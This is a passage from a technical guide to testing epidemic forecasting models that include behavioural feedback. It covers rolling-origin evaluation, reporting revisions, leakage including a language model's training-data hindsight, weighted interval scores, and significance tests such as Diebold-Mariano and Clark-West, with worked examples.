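5. Move the origin to week 9, refit both models to weeks 1 to 9, and forecast weeks 10 to 13. Continue until week 16, the last origin with four weeks of data after it.

This gives nine origins and 36 forecasts per model, nine at each horizon. Refitting at each origin is essential because if the forecaster estimated ζ, the strength of people's response to deaths, once from all 20 weeks, the forecast from week 8 would depend partly on data from the weeks it is supposed to predict.

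The first forecast origin should have enough data before it to estimate the parameters. A few weeks of rising deaths contain little information about ζ, so the earliest forecasts depend mainly on its prior. Starting at week 12 would reduce this problem but leave only five origins.

Testing from a single forecast origin is risky because the result may depend on the origin. Hong and colleagues made forecasts with their behavioural model after 90, 120 and 150 days of training data, but compared it with the version without behaviour only after 120 days. In Texas, the behavioural model's median forecasts after 90 days were consistently too low, while those after 120 and 150 days matched the timing and size of the second peak. The 34% improvement at 60 days in Texas might have been much smaller if the models had been compared after 90 days of training data.

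The steps above use an expanding window, which keeps all the data since week 1. A fixed window keeps only the latest weeks, such as the last eight. An expanding window gives more precise estimates if the parameters stay the same. It is also more likely to include both a rise and a fall, which makes a response to deaths easier to estimate. A fixed window adapts faster when something changes, such as the share of infected people who die.

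The choice of window can favour one of the models. A constant transmission rate usually fits the last few weeks much better than a whole wave, so an expanding window puts the baseline at a disadvantage. The forecaster can run the baseline with both kinds of window, or keep all the data and give recent weeks more weight. Hong and colleagues weighted their data so that an observation counts half as much as one made 35 days later.

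The forecaster should also report each horizon separately. Wang and colleagues, for example, forecast 7, 14 and 28 days ahead. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so the longest horizon dominates an overall average, which can hide that a model is better at 7 days but worse at 28.

### Using the data as they stood at the time

Health agencies keep adding late reports to the death counts for recent weeks. Suppose 100 people die every week, but by the forecast origin the agency has recorded 100, 95 and 80 deaths for the last three weeks. Persistence forecasts 80 deaths, which is 20% too low. A model that continues the apparent decline from 95 to 80 at the same percentage rate forecasts only about 40 deaths for four weeks ahead.

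A fair test gives both models the published figures as they stood on each origin date and scores their forecasts against the final figures. If nobody kept the earlier versions, the forecaster can estimate how incomplete recent weeks usually were and reduce the final figures for those weeks by that amount. Using final data throughout makes forecasting look easier than it was. It may also change which model scores better, because missing reports cause larger errors in a model that follows trends than in one that repeats the last value.

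### Why random gaps are too easy

A forecaster could instead hold back randomly chosen weeks. Like leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO), this mostly tests how well a model fills gaps. *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models* (Liu and Rue, 2024) calls this task interpolation.

Interpolation can be much easier than forecasting. Suppose each week's deaths equal the previous week's plus an independent random change with mean zero and variance s². The best forecast has an expected squared error of s² one week ahead and 4s² four weeks ahead. If the deaths in the weeks before and after a missing week are both known, the best estimate is their average, with an expected squared error of s²/2. A test that held out isolated weeks at random would therefore underestimate the four-week error by a factor of eight.

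Random gaps also help some models more than others. A curve with a separate transmission rate for each week can fill a gap smoothly because the data on both sides constrain it. In a real forecast, it can only carry forward its last estimated rate, which may be poor. The behavioural model has less freedom to fill gaps, but its feedback rule still applies after the data end. The flexible curve could therefore score better on random gaps even if the behavioural model forecasts better.

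Liu and Rue propose removing the observation to be predicted along with its neighbours. For a simple time series, this might mean removing five weeks and predicting the middle one. They describe this as something between interpolation and prediction. In the random-change example, the expected squared error would be 1.5s², still half that of a true three-week forecast. Their method is useful when the prediction task is unclear, but an epidemic forecaster knows that the task is to predict later weeks from earlier ones.

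### Leave-future-out cross-validation

The Bayesian form of rolling-origin testing is leave-future-out cross-validation (LFO). Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, define its score as

elpd = Σ log p(next M observations | y₁, …, yᵢ)

where the sum runs from i = L to i = N − M. N is the number of observations, L is the smallest number the forecaster accepts as a basis for forecasting, and M is the number of steps ahead. Higher is better. With N = 20, L = 8 and M = 4, the sum has nine terms, one for each origin in the steps above.

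Each term is the joint log probability of the next four weeks, so the score also depends on how well the model describes how errors in successive weeks are related. A hospital that only needs to forecast admissions four weeks ahead can score the fourth week alone, as in Liu and Rue's version.

If L were 0 and M were 1, the sum would be the log marginal likelihood. Starting at L = 8 leaves out the early forecasts that make a Bayes factor so sensitive to the priors. A wide prior for ζ therefore distorts the comparison less, as long as the first eight weeks of data rule out absurd values of ζ.

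Refitting a Bayesian model at every origin can be slow, so Bürkner and colleagues fit the model at one origin and reweight its posterior draws as each new observation arrives. They refit only when the Pareto-k diagnostic, also used as a warning sign in LOO, rises above 0.7. For 98 annual measurements of the water level of Lake Huron, with at least 20 years of data before each one-year forecast, they needed only three refits for 78 predictions. The approximate score was −93.6, compared with an exact score of −93.5 from refitting at every origin.

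LOO gave −88.9 for the same model, which overstates how well it forecasts. In simulations, LOO was too optimistic for every type of model except a constant one, especially for series with a trend. Epidemics nearly always have a trend, so this bias is a particular concern for them. The 20-week example needs only nine quick refits, so the forecaster can skip the approximation.

### Absolute error and the weighted interval score

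The absolute error is the distance between the forecast, usually its median, and the outcome. If the median is 100 deaths and 140 people die, the absolute error is 40. It doesn't depend on how wide the forecast's uncertainty range was.

The weighted interval score (WIS) takes this into account. Suppose a prediction interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Its interval score is

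IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The first term penalises width and the second penalises a miss. With K intervals, a median m and an outcome y,

WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2)·ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. Forecasters commonly use 11 intervals, but two are enough for an example. A narrow forecast has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 90–110 and a 90% interval of 75–125. A wide forecast has the same median, a 50% interval of 80–120 and a 90% interval of 50–150.

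If 140 people die, the outcome is 30 above the narrow 50% interval and 15 above the narrow 90% interval. The interval scores are 20 + 4 × 30 = 140 and 50 + 20 × 15 = 350, so

WIS = (½ × 40 + 0.25 × 140 + 0.05 × 350)/2.5 = 29

| Observed deaths | Absolute error of both forecasts | WIS, narrow forecast | WIS, wide forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 140 | 40 | 29 | 22 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one only when the outcome is near the median. The weighted interval score (WIS) is in the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error if all the intervals shrink to a single point.

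Because WIS grows with the number of deaths, weeks near the peak dominate its average. Suppose the richer model scores 30 against the baseline's 40 at the peak, and 9 against 6 in the tail. The richer model's average WIS is 15% lower. But the ratios of its scores to the baseline's are 0.75 and 1.5, and their geometric mean of 1.06 slightly favours the baseline. The protocol should therefore state in advance whether the forecaster will average the scores or the ratios.

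To calculate WIS for persistence, the forecaster needs prediction intervals. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, build them from past weekly changes. If weekly deaths have been 10, 14, 20 and 28, the changes are 4, 6 and 8. They add the negatives, −4, −6 and −8, so that the median forecast stays at 28. A simulated value for two weeks ahead is 28 plus two changes drawn at random from the six, and many simulations give the intervals.

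### Removing behaviour from a forecasting model

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) reports one of the largest rolling tests of behavioural feedback, which began with 61 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Curve-fitting and machine-learning models did better than most compartmental models over short horizons but worse beyond four or five weeks. The most accurate group on average, over both short and long horizons, was compartmental models that adjusted their current number of infections to the latest data before forecasting.

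Those results are only associations, since the models differed in many ways. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple model of their own, SEIRb, with the transmission rate

β = β0·w/(1 + α·f)^γ

Here w is the effect of the weather, and f is the risk that people perceive, which follows deaths per person with a delay. The delay can be different when deaths rise than when they fall, because people may take precautions faster than they abandon them. The parameters α and γ determine how strongly transmission responds. Just before each forecast, the modellers reset the numbers of exposed and infectious people to match recent data.

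They compared SEIRb with three reduced versions, which respectively lacked the behavioural response, the resetting and the weather effect. They fitted each version separately in 53 US states and territories, using data up to each of 46 weekly dates from May 2020 to March 2021. They then forecast deaths 1 to 20 weeks ahead and measured the absolute error per person in 46,116 comparisons with observed deaths for each version.

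SEIRb had lower errors than the median of all available forecasts, which usually beats a typical single model. Without the behavioural response, it did significantly worse than that median and worse than most of the individual models. Rahmandad and colleagues graph this loss of accuracy but do not give it as a percentage. Of the three features, the behavioural response helped most. Resetting noticeably improved forecasts up to about eight weeks ahead, and the weather mattered more at longer horizons.

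This is good evidence that a model of several waves needs transmission to vary, but weaker evidence that it varies in response to deaths in particular. Without the feedback, only the weather can change transmission, so by March 2021 the model had to fit about a year of lockdowns and reopenings with a single β0. A baseline fitted only to recent weeks would have been a harder test.

Persistence again did well, outperforming many of the Hub's models. Rahmandad and colleagues suggest this is because people respond to changes in deaths. They become careful when deaths rise, until each case infects fewer than one other person, and relax when deaths fall, so transmission recovers. Both reactions push the number of new infections per case towards one, where deaths stay roughly level, as persistence predicts. If this is right, persistence benefits from behavioural feedback without modelling it, and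 a behavioural model that only ties with persistence may still have the right mechanism.

The 46,116 comparisons are also far from independent, because the waves in different states were connected. A model that happened to get the autumn 2020 peak right would score well in many states at once.

Rahmandad and colleagues caution that they built SEIRb after the events, and that it probably benefited from later knowledge and from hindsight biases they may not have noticed. This matters most when they compare it with the Hub's models, whose developers had to forecast in real time. Comparing SEIRb with its reduced versions is safer because the same people built them all with the same knowledge. But the test data had still influenced the design, because the decision to include behaviour came from studying which models had forecast these same deaths well.

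### Three behavioural models in nine places

Gozzi and colleagues compared three ways of representing behaviour in the first COVID-19 wave. All three start from the same SEIR model with age groups.

- The mobility model reduces contacts according to Google's records of people's movements. When forecasting, it holds mobility at its last known value.
- The cautious-group model moves susceptible people into a group with a lower risk of infection as reported deaths rise, and lets them return later.
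- The death-response model reduces transmission directly, according to the previous day's deaths and the cumulative total.

Gozzi and colleagues tested the models on data from Bogotá, Chicago, Gauteng in South Africa, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro and Santiago de Chile. Starting with at least four weekly counts, they fitted each model, forecast the next four weeks, moved the forecast origin forward a week and repeated this to the end of the wave. They divided each model's average weighted interval score (WIS) over the four weeks by that of persistence, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better than persistence.

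| Model | Median WIS relative to persistence | Share of forecasts better than persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Mobility | 0.67 | 60% |
| Death response | 0.83 | 58% |

The medians do not reflect how bad the worst forecasts were. Although they look impressive, at least three in ten forecasts from every model failed to beat persistence. The mobility model did significantly worse than persistence in Bogotá, as did the death-response model in Rio de Janeiro.

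None of the three was an SEIR model without behaviour. The study can therefore show which representation of behaviour forecasts best, but not whether behavioural feedback improved the forecasts, because the advantage over persistence may come from the ordinary epidemic equations. In a supplementary test, all three also beat two growth-curve models, but those, like persistence, have no epidemic equations.

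Gozzi and colleagues also fitted each model to the whole wave and calculated BIC weights, the approximate probability that each model is the best of the three. In six places, the model with the highest weight also had the lowest median relative WIS. In the other three, it did not:

| Place | Error of fit, cautious-group model | Error of fit, mobility model | BIC's choice | Best forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
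| Chicago | 0.14 | 0.20 | Cautious group (99.9%) | Mobility |
| London | 0.07 | 0.12 | Cautious group (95.4%) | Mobility |
| Gauteng | 0.25 | 0.32 | Mobility (94.2%) | Cautious group |

The errors of fit are average absolute errors as a share of average weekly deaths. In all three places the difference between the two models' forecasts was statistically significant. In Chicago, the model with a BIC weight of 99.9% forecast worse than the other model.

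In Chicago and London, the cautious-group model fitted the completed wave more closely than the mobility model but forecast less well. It may need data from the decline to estimate how quickly people become cautious and relax again, while the mobility model gets some of this information from phone records. In Gauteng, the mobility model had the better BIC despite its worse fit because it has fewer fitted parameters. BIC doesn't count the mobility data as parameters, and those data were misleading because mobility fell early in 2020, when cases and deaths were still rising.

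For the forecasts, Gozzi and colleagues used a different fitting method that gives recent weeks more weight, and they scored the whole range of predictions instead of just the median curve, so the disagreement doesn't test BIC alone. Still, a forecaster who chose a model by its BIC weight would have chosen wrongly in a third of the places.

Two models with similar fits and forecasts can still give very different estimates of R0. In Santiago, the mobility and cautious-group models had almost equal errors of fit (0.24 and 0.25), and their forecasts did not differ significantly. But the mobility model estimated R0 at 4.20 (90% interval 3.96–4.42), while the cautious-group model estimated it at 1.87 (1.69–2.04). A low WIS in Santiago therefore did not guarantee a correct estimate of R0.

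Gozzi and colleagues used the death counts available years later, after all revisions. They argue that this should affect the models about equally. That is plausible for the three models, which share the same epidemic equations. It is less plausible for the comparison with persistence, because persistence doesn't extrapolate a false decline in incomplete data.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast origin enters the model. Ordinary data preparation can cause it. A centred seven-day average for the last training day includes the three days after it, so smoothing the whole record before splitting it puts later data into the training set. Counts revised after the origin also leak later information, as do records of mobility or government policy that extend past the origin.

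A simple check detects leakage through the data. The forecaster replaces every value after the origin with something absurd, such as a million deaths a day, and reruns the entire procedure, including the smoothing. If the forecast changes, later data are reaching the model. (The check can't detect revisions to counts from before the origin, which require the earlier published versions.)

Choosing between models can also cause leakage. Suppose the forecaster tries five feedback rules, scores them all on weeks 9 to 20 and reports the best. The forecaster has then used those weeks to select the rule, so they are no longer an independent test of it. The forecaster could instead choose the rule by its forecasts for weeks 9 to 14 and use only weeks 15 to 20 for the final comparison, though a six-week test would be very noisy.

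The hardest kind of leakage to remove is the modeller's own knowledge of what happened. Anyone who builds a COVID-19 model today knows that the disease came in waves and that people grew tired of restrictions, and can write equations that reflect this even if the model is fitted only to earlier data.

### A language model as the behavioural layer

Forecasts from a large language model can contain the same hindsight, because the model's training text may describe the epidemic it has to forecast. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a large language model in place of a behavioural equation. Their system, GABLE, starts from 650 diaries in which French people listed their contacts on an ordinary day before the pandemic. For each week, the language model receives a person's age and diary, the current restrictions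 and the state of the epidemic, and selects the contacts that would still take place. These contacts determine how often different age groups meet in an epidemic model. The language model's instructions for the following week include the hospital admissions projected by the epidemic model.

Mao and colleagues tested GABLE on the autumn 2020 wave in France. They made forecasts one to four weeks ahead from 13 weekly origins between 14 September and 7 December. The main comparison model used the same epidemic model but estimated contacts from mobility data and held them at their latest level during the forecast. GABLE's average weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the mobility version and 3,047 to 4,148 for three statistical methods. GABLE beat the mobility version at 11 of the 13 origins.

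At one week ahead, GABLE and ARIMA had nearly the same weighted interval score (WIS), 782 and 781. GABLE's advantage appeared at two to four weeks, where its WIS was about half that of the mobility version. Its 95% prediction intervals contained 96% of the outcomes, compared with 71% to 83% for the other methods.

Mao and colleagues used a version with fixed pre-pandemic contacts to reconstruct the epidemic afterwards, but did not include it in their forecasts. In the reconstruction, a fitted correction factor scaled all contacts up or down, and the fixed-contact version estimated total admissions to within about 2%. A forecast that kept both the contacts and the latest correction factor constant would have been easy to run and might have been a strong baseline. Without it, the results show that GABLE beat one particular use of mobility data, but not how much its changing contacts contributed.

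The language model's training data could easily have covered how the pandemic went. Mao and colleagues made the forecasts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, well after the autumn 2020 wave. Its training text almost certainly included accounts of the French lockdowns and how people behaved during them.

To reduce the risk, Mao and colleagues left the dates and the name of the disease out of the instructions. But the instructions still mentioned France, real admission figures and a detailed list of restrictions, which would be enough for many human readers to recognise the period. Mao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two other sets of instructions:

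| Information given to the language model | Average WIS |
|---|---|
| No country, and words such as "high" or "rising" instead of figures | 1,380 |
| Country and figures, but no dates or disease name (main test) | 1,298 |
| COVID-19, France and the calendar week all named | 1,241 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend much on whether the language model can identify the episode. The differences are small compared with the gap to the mobility version, but the scores improve with each addition of identifying information, as they would if there were leakage. The first version's lack of exact figures, which a forecaster in 2020 would legitimately have had, could also explain why it did worst.

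A more basic weakness of the test is that even the most heavily masked instructions describe a respiratory disease, closed workplaces, stay-at-home orders and many weeks of restrictions. If the language model associates that combination with COVID-19, its answers would be similar in all three versions even if it relies on what it learned about the pandemic. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an influence from the training data.

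GABLE's largest errors came from forecasts made in the weeks of 12 and 26 October, shortly before the second national lockdown. It projected far more contacts than the later reconstruction showed, which is some evidence against the crudest form of leakage, in which the language model simply reproduces the fall in contacts that followed. But the language model was instructed to assume that the current restrictions would continue. It could still have drawn on descriptions of how French people had behaved under those restrictions, which is what a behavioural model is supposed to predict.

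The researchers also introduced some hindsight. In their instructions, they told the language model that people had grown tired of the restrictions. They took some of the epidemic model's settings, such as the risk of severe illness by age, from studies published after the forecast dates, and the admissions data include later corrections for reporting delays. The mobility version used the same epidemic settings and data, so these do not obviously favour GABLE over it. The settings may have given both an advantage over the statistical methods, which did not use this information.

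Better masking cannot remove what a language model learned in training. To exclude that knowledge, a test must use an outbreak that occurred after the model's training cutoff, as with pretrained forecasting models, and preferably forecasts saved before the outcomes are known. Mao and colleagues also say their system needs testing on new epidemics.

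## Deciding whether a difference in forecast scores is more than chance

Suppose a forecaster uses the behavioural model and persistence to predict deaths two weeks ahead from each of nine weekly forecast origins. The average weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, is 17 for the behavioural model and 20 for persistence. The behavioural model's score is 15% lower, but two or three lucky weeks could produce that difference.

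### Paired differences and overlapping forecasts

Both models forecast the same weeks, so the forecaster should subtract one score from the other at each origin before averaging. A week in which deaths jump unexpectedly gives both models bad scores, and the subtraction removes much of this shared difficulty. Let dₜ be the score of persistence minus the score of the behavioural model at origin t, so that positive values favour the behavioural model. In this invented example the nine differences are

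6, 8, 5, 1, −2, −1, 3, 4, 3

and their average, d̄, is 3.

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = d̄/√(V/n)

V = γ₀ + 2·(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here n is the number of origins, h is the horizon in weeks, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k weeks apart. If the two models are equally accurate on average and n is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

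The formula needs the covariances because successive forecasts made more than one week ahead cover overlapping periods. For example, a forecast for week 10 made in week 8 and a forecast for week 11 made in week 9 are both made before week 10, so an unexpected outbreak that week affects both errors. At a horizon of h weeks, forecasts made up to h − 1 weeks apart share at least one week of surprises.

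In the example, γ₀ is 9.3 and γ₁ is 5.7. If the forecaster ignores the overlap and uses γ₀ alone, DM is 2.95, with a p-value of 0.003. Including γ₁ raises V to 20.7 and lowers DM to 1.98, with a p-value of 0.048.

Even this is too optimistic for nine forecasts. In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction for small samples, in which the estimate of V tends to be too low. The forecaster multiplies DM by

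√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With n = 9 and h = 2 the factor is 0.83, the statistic is 1.65 and the p-value is 0.14. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −1.2 to 7.2.

The correction doesn't fix a bad estimate of V. If the same nine differences had come from forecasts four weeks ahead, V would also include γ₂ and γ₃, which are negative here, and it would fall to 8.7. That is less than γ₀ alone, which would imply that overlapping forecasts are more informative than separate ones. Three covariances estimated from nine numbers are mostly noise. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that V is frequently negative in such cases, which leaves DM undefined.

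Score differences can also stay correlated for longer than the forecast horizon implies, because successive fits use nearly the same data. In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) simulated one-step forecasts from two equally accurate methods, one of which averaged the last ten observations. With 100 forecasts and strongly skewed noise, a Diebold–Mariano test with a standard adjustment for correlation rejected equal accuracy 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

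A simpler test rejected it 5% of the time. This test divides the forecasts into K consecutive blocks, averages the score differences within each block, and applies an ordinary t-test to the K averages. In the example, three blocks of three weeks have averages of 6.3, −0.7 and 3.3, which give a t statistic of 1.48, far below the threshold of 4.30 for two degrees of freedom. Three-week blocks are probably too short to be independent, so the evidence may be even weaker than this result suggests.

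Cooper and colleagues suggest that when errors are correlated, joint scores for several weeks may be better for choosing a model, even if the forecaster only needs predictions one step ahead.

### Why a useless parameter needs an allowance

Unlike persistence, the baseline with constant transmission is a special case of the behavioural model. If people don't respond to deaths, estimating ζ only adds error, so the behavioural model should forecast slightly worse than this baseline. Equal scores would therefore be some evidence that people do respond to deaths.

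Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, work out how much worse. Let y be the outcome, f₁ the baseline's forecast, f₂ the richer model's forecast, and e₁ = y − f₁ the baseline's error. Then

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = 2·e₁·(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)²

If ζ is zero, nothing known when the forecast is made predicts the baseline's error, apart from small errors in the baseline's parameters. The first term on the right therefore averages about zero. The second term is negative whenever the two forecasts differ. The richer model's mean squared error should then exceed the baseline's by about the mean squared difference between the forecasts.

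The Clark–West adjustment subtracts this expected handicap from the richer model's error. Suppose the baseline's mean squared error is 4.0, the richer model's is 4.1, and the mean squared gap between their forecasts is 0.5:

adjusted difference = 4.0 − (4.1 − 0.5) = +0.4

A useless parameter would have made the richer model's forecast score worse by about 0.5, but the score was worse by only 0.1. Although the raw difference favours the baseline, the difference adjusted for this expected loss favours the mechanism.

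The forecaster calculates the adjusted difference at each origin and divides the average by its standard error, which must allow for overlap between forecasts if the horizon is longer than one step. Only large positive values of this statistic count as evidence, so the thresholds are 1.282 for a 10% test and 1.645 for a 5% test. If the average were 0.4 and its standard error 0.2, the statistic would be 2.0, and the forecaster could reject a value of zero for ζ at the 5% level. If the standard error were 0.4, the statistic would be 1.0, which is below both thresholds.

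The adjusted difference is twice the average of e₁·(f₂ − f₁), so that average is 0.2. It is positive because the richer model tended to move the forecast in the right direction, but the model moved it too far. A forecast 40% of the way from the baseline to the richer model would have had a mean squared error of 3.92, lower than that of either model. The forecaster knows the 40% only in hindsight, but to use the mechanism on later data, it would be sensible to try averaging the two models or using a prior that keeps ζ smaller.

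Clark and West simulated 48 settings in which the extra parameters were useless. Their adjusted test, run at the 10% level, rejected the baseline between 5% and 10% of the time, with a median of 8%. Without the adjustment the median was under 1%, so the raw comparison rarely produces a false alarm, but it also misses real effects. In a setting where a real effect reduced the squared error by about 5%, the adjusted test detected it 19% of the time with 360 forecasts, and the raw comparison 3% of the time. An epidemic forecaster with nine forecast origins is very unlikely to detect an effect that small by either method.

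In one of their real examples, the adjustment changes the conclusion. They forecast US economic growth for 80 quarters, with and without an index of economic activity. When they refitted both models to a moving window of data, the mean squared error was 3.93 with the index and 3.89 without it. After an adjustment of about 1.0, the test statistic was 2.07. For monthly stock returns, adding the ratio of dividends to prices raised the error from 18.92 to 19.57. The adjustment almost exactly offset that increase, so the test statistic was only 0.04 and gave no sign that the ratio helped.

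Several of the test's assumptions fit epidemic models badly. The adjustment applies to squared errors and has no equally simple version for WIS, so the forecaster must use the models' mean forecasts. The theory covers least-squares models, and for longer horizons it assumes a separate equation for each horizon, whereas an epidemic model runs one set of equations forward. The rule that ζ can't be negative also complicates the test, because the two forecasts coincide and the adjusted difference is zero whenever the estimate of ζ is exactly zero.

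The safest way to get a p-value is therefore to simulate many outbreaks from the fitted baseline, repeat the whole rolling-origin procedure on each, and count how often the adjusted difference is at least as large as the one in the real data. This takes more computing than the simulated likelihood-ratio test because each simulated outbreak needs a new fit at every origin.

### A real mechanism or a better forecast

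The behavioural model's forecasts were still slightly worse, so an adjusted difference of +0.4 does not mean that a hospital should switch to it. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, divide the tests into two families. Clark–West tests whether the mechanism would improve forecasts if the forecaster knew the true parameter values. The other family, based on Giacomini and White (2003), *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compares the models' forecasts when the forecaster has to estimate the parameters.

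Giacomini and White's test compares forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the fitting procedure and the amount of past data used. In its basic form, it is a Diebold–Mariano test on the raw differences in score. For example, if the raw difference is −0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 0.3. This interval includes zero, so the forecasts don't show which method is better.

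Both results can be right because, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry's calculation showed, estimating a weak but real effect can add more forecast error than including the effect removes. A researcher deciding whether to keep studying people's response to deaths, or to collect more data on it, should look at the Clark–West result. A health agency choosing a model for next month should look at the raw difference in forecast scores, on the scale that reflects the consequences of its forecast errors.

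The Giacomini–White test requires a limit on how much past data each fit uses, such as the latest ten weeks. Otherwise the parameter estimates would keep improving, and the method under test would keep changing. The result applies only to that amount of data, so a behavioural model that forecasts worse than the baseline with ten weeks of data might forecast better with 50.

Giacomini and White also propose a conditional test of whether information available at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. A forecaster might regress the score differences on whether deaths are rising, then use the behavioural model when the regression predicts it will score better and the baseline otherwise. The approach is attractive for epidemics because the two models differ most around a peak.

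However, the hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy is unlikely to hold exactly. Zhu and Timmermann prove that, for squared error, it holds only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between the two forecasts at every origin. If one bank's inflation forecasts were conditionally as accurate as those of two other banks, those two banks would therefore have to issue identical forecasts. Zhu and Timmermann argue that forecasts with estimated parameters can't meet the halfway condition. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs a case that does meet it, but describes such cases as strange and very unlikely in economic data.

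Testing an implausible hypothesis is a problem here because the test usually doesn't reject it reliably. In McCracken's simulations, the test rarely detected departures from the hypothesis more than 70% of the time, even with large numbers of forecasts, so a forecaster who fails to reject it has learned little. The regression can still suggest when to use each model, but the forecaster should check any such rule on a later wave. For the main comparison, equal average accuracy is the more sensible hypothesis to test.

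### Many locations, one epidemic

Forecasting deaths in 50 states instead of one produces 50 times as many score differences, but much less than 50 times as much information, because the same variant, holidays and national news reach most states within weeks of each other.

If the differences have the same variance in every state and every pair of states has correlation ρ, then N states contain as much information about the average difference as

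N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent states. With N = 50 and ρ = 0.3 this is about 3.2. A forecaster who treats the states as independent will calculate a standard error about four times too small, and a difference of half a true standard error will look significant.

One remedy is to average the differences over all states at each forecast origin and then test the single series of averages. The variation in these averages already reflects any correlation between states on the same date. The forecaster should decide beforehand whether large and small states count equally, because unscaled errors give most of the weight to the states with the most deaths.

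The averages may still be correlated over a whole wave. Following the block test of Zhu and Timmermann, a forecaster could treat each wave as one block, provided that the waves are roughly independent and the average difference stays the same from wave to wave. New variants and vaccines make it doubtful that the difference stays the same. With three waves, t must exceed 4.30 for significance at the 5% level. With two waves it must exceed 12.7, and with one wave the forecaster can't calculate it, however many states the data cover. A study of one wave can measure how much better a model forecast that wave, but it can't directly measure how the advantage varies between waves.

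### Searching over many variants

A forecaster who tries ten feedback rules and reports the best can win by luck on forecast scores, as on AIC. Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests the best result while allowing for the search. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the average score difference from the baseline for each of the ten rules, and note the largest.
2. Subtract each rule's own average from its differences, so that no rule has an advantage.
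3. Draw blocks of consecutive origins at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the original. Use the same blocks for all ten rules.
4. Calculate the ten averages again and record the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest average is at least as big as the one in step 1.

Drawing the same blocks of weeks for every rule preserves the similarity between rules, so the p-value accounts for ten near copies of one rule having fewer chances of a lucky win than ten different rules. Drawing blocks instead of single weeks preserves the correlation over time, but nine origins contain too few blocks for the method to work well.

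White's method also has trouble with nested models. *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) points out that his theory assumes the test statistics become normal in large samples, which is not true for the nested comparisons in that paper. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) offers newer tests that allow two or more models to overlap. The two-model version adds a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano ratio, which can otherwise both shrink towards zero. An epidemic forecaster can instead simulate outbreaks and repeat the whole model search on each one, as with the likelihood-ratio test.

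The search often includes choices other than the model. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, report that trying different start dates for the test period and keeping the best one can more than quadruple the false-alarm rate of a 5% test. The simulation should therefore repeat the choice of start date too.

### Whether held-back tests waste data

Inoue and Kilian dispute the view, held by many forecasters, that held-back data is the only convincing test of a model. They argue that when the question is whether an extra variable has any predictive value at all, a test on the full sample is just as reliable as a held-back test if both use the right thresholds. The full-sample test is usually more powerful, because a held-back test scores only part of the data and estimates the parameters from shorter records.

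In their simulations with one candidate variable, full-sample tests detected a real effect more often than held-back tests for every effect size and data split they tried. The advantage was largest for a one-sided test, which uses the knowledge that an effect can only go in one direction. The response to deaths can only go in one direction, since ζ can't be negative. When the simulations included a search over two variables, the one-sided full-sample test still did best, but the two-sided one sometimes did worse than tests that moved the forecast origin forward.

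They also argue that holding data back does not prevent a researcher from searching for a model that passes the test, because the researcher can see the held-back result, change the model and run the test again.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, takes a similar view of the Diebold-Mariano test. He and Mariano intended it to compare forecasts, such as those published by two institutions, rather than models. He argues that simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist for comparing models.

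Hansen and Timmermann reply that useless models are much less likely to win by chance when tested on held-back data. They simulated 50 observations that none of the available variables could predict. When a single model with four useless variables was fitted and scored on the full sample, it had a 5% chance of improving the fit by a set margin. When the parameters were estimated from separate data, a researcher had to try all 4,845 ways of choosing four variables out of 20 before the chance of beating the true model by that margin reached 5%. Each useless variable makes held-back forecasts worse on average, so a model can only win if luck more than offsets that loss.

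These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different thresholds. Hansen and Timmermann compare the raw scores with ordinary thresholds, which don't correct for the richer model's handicap. Inoue and Kilian use thresholds that do. The Clark–West adjustment also corrects for the handicap, and so, as Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge, it removes much of the protection that held-back data gives against a search over many rules. A forecaster who reports an adjusted difference of +0.4 after trying ten rules therefore can't argue that held-back data made the search harmless.

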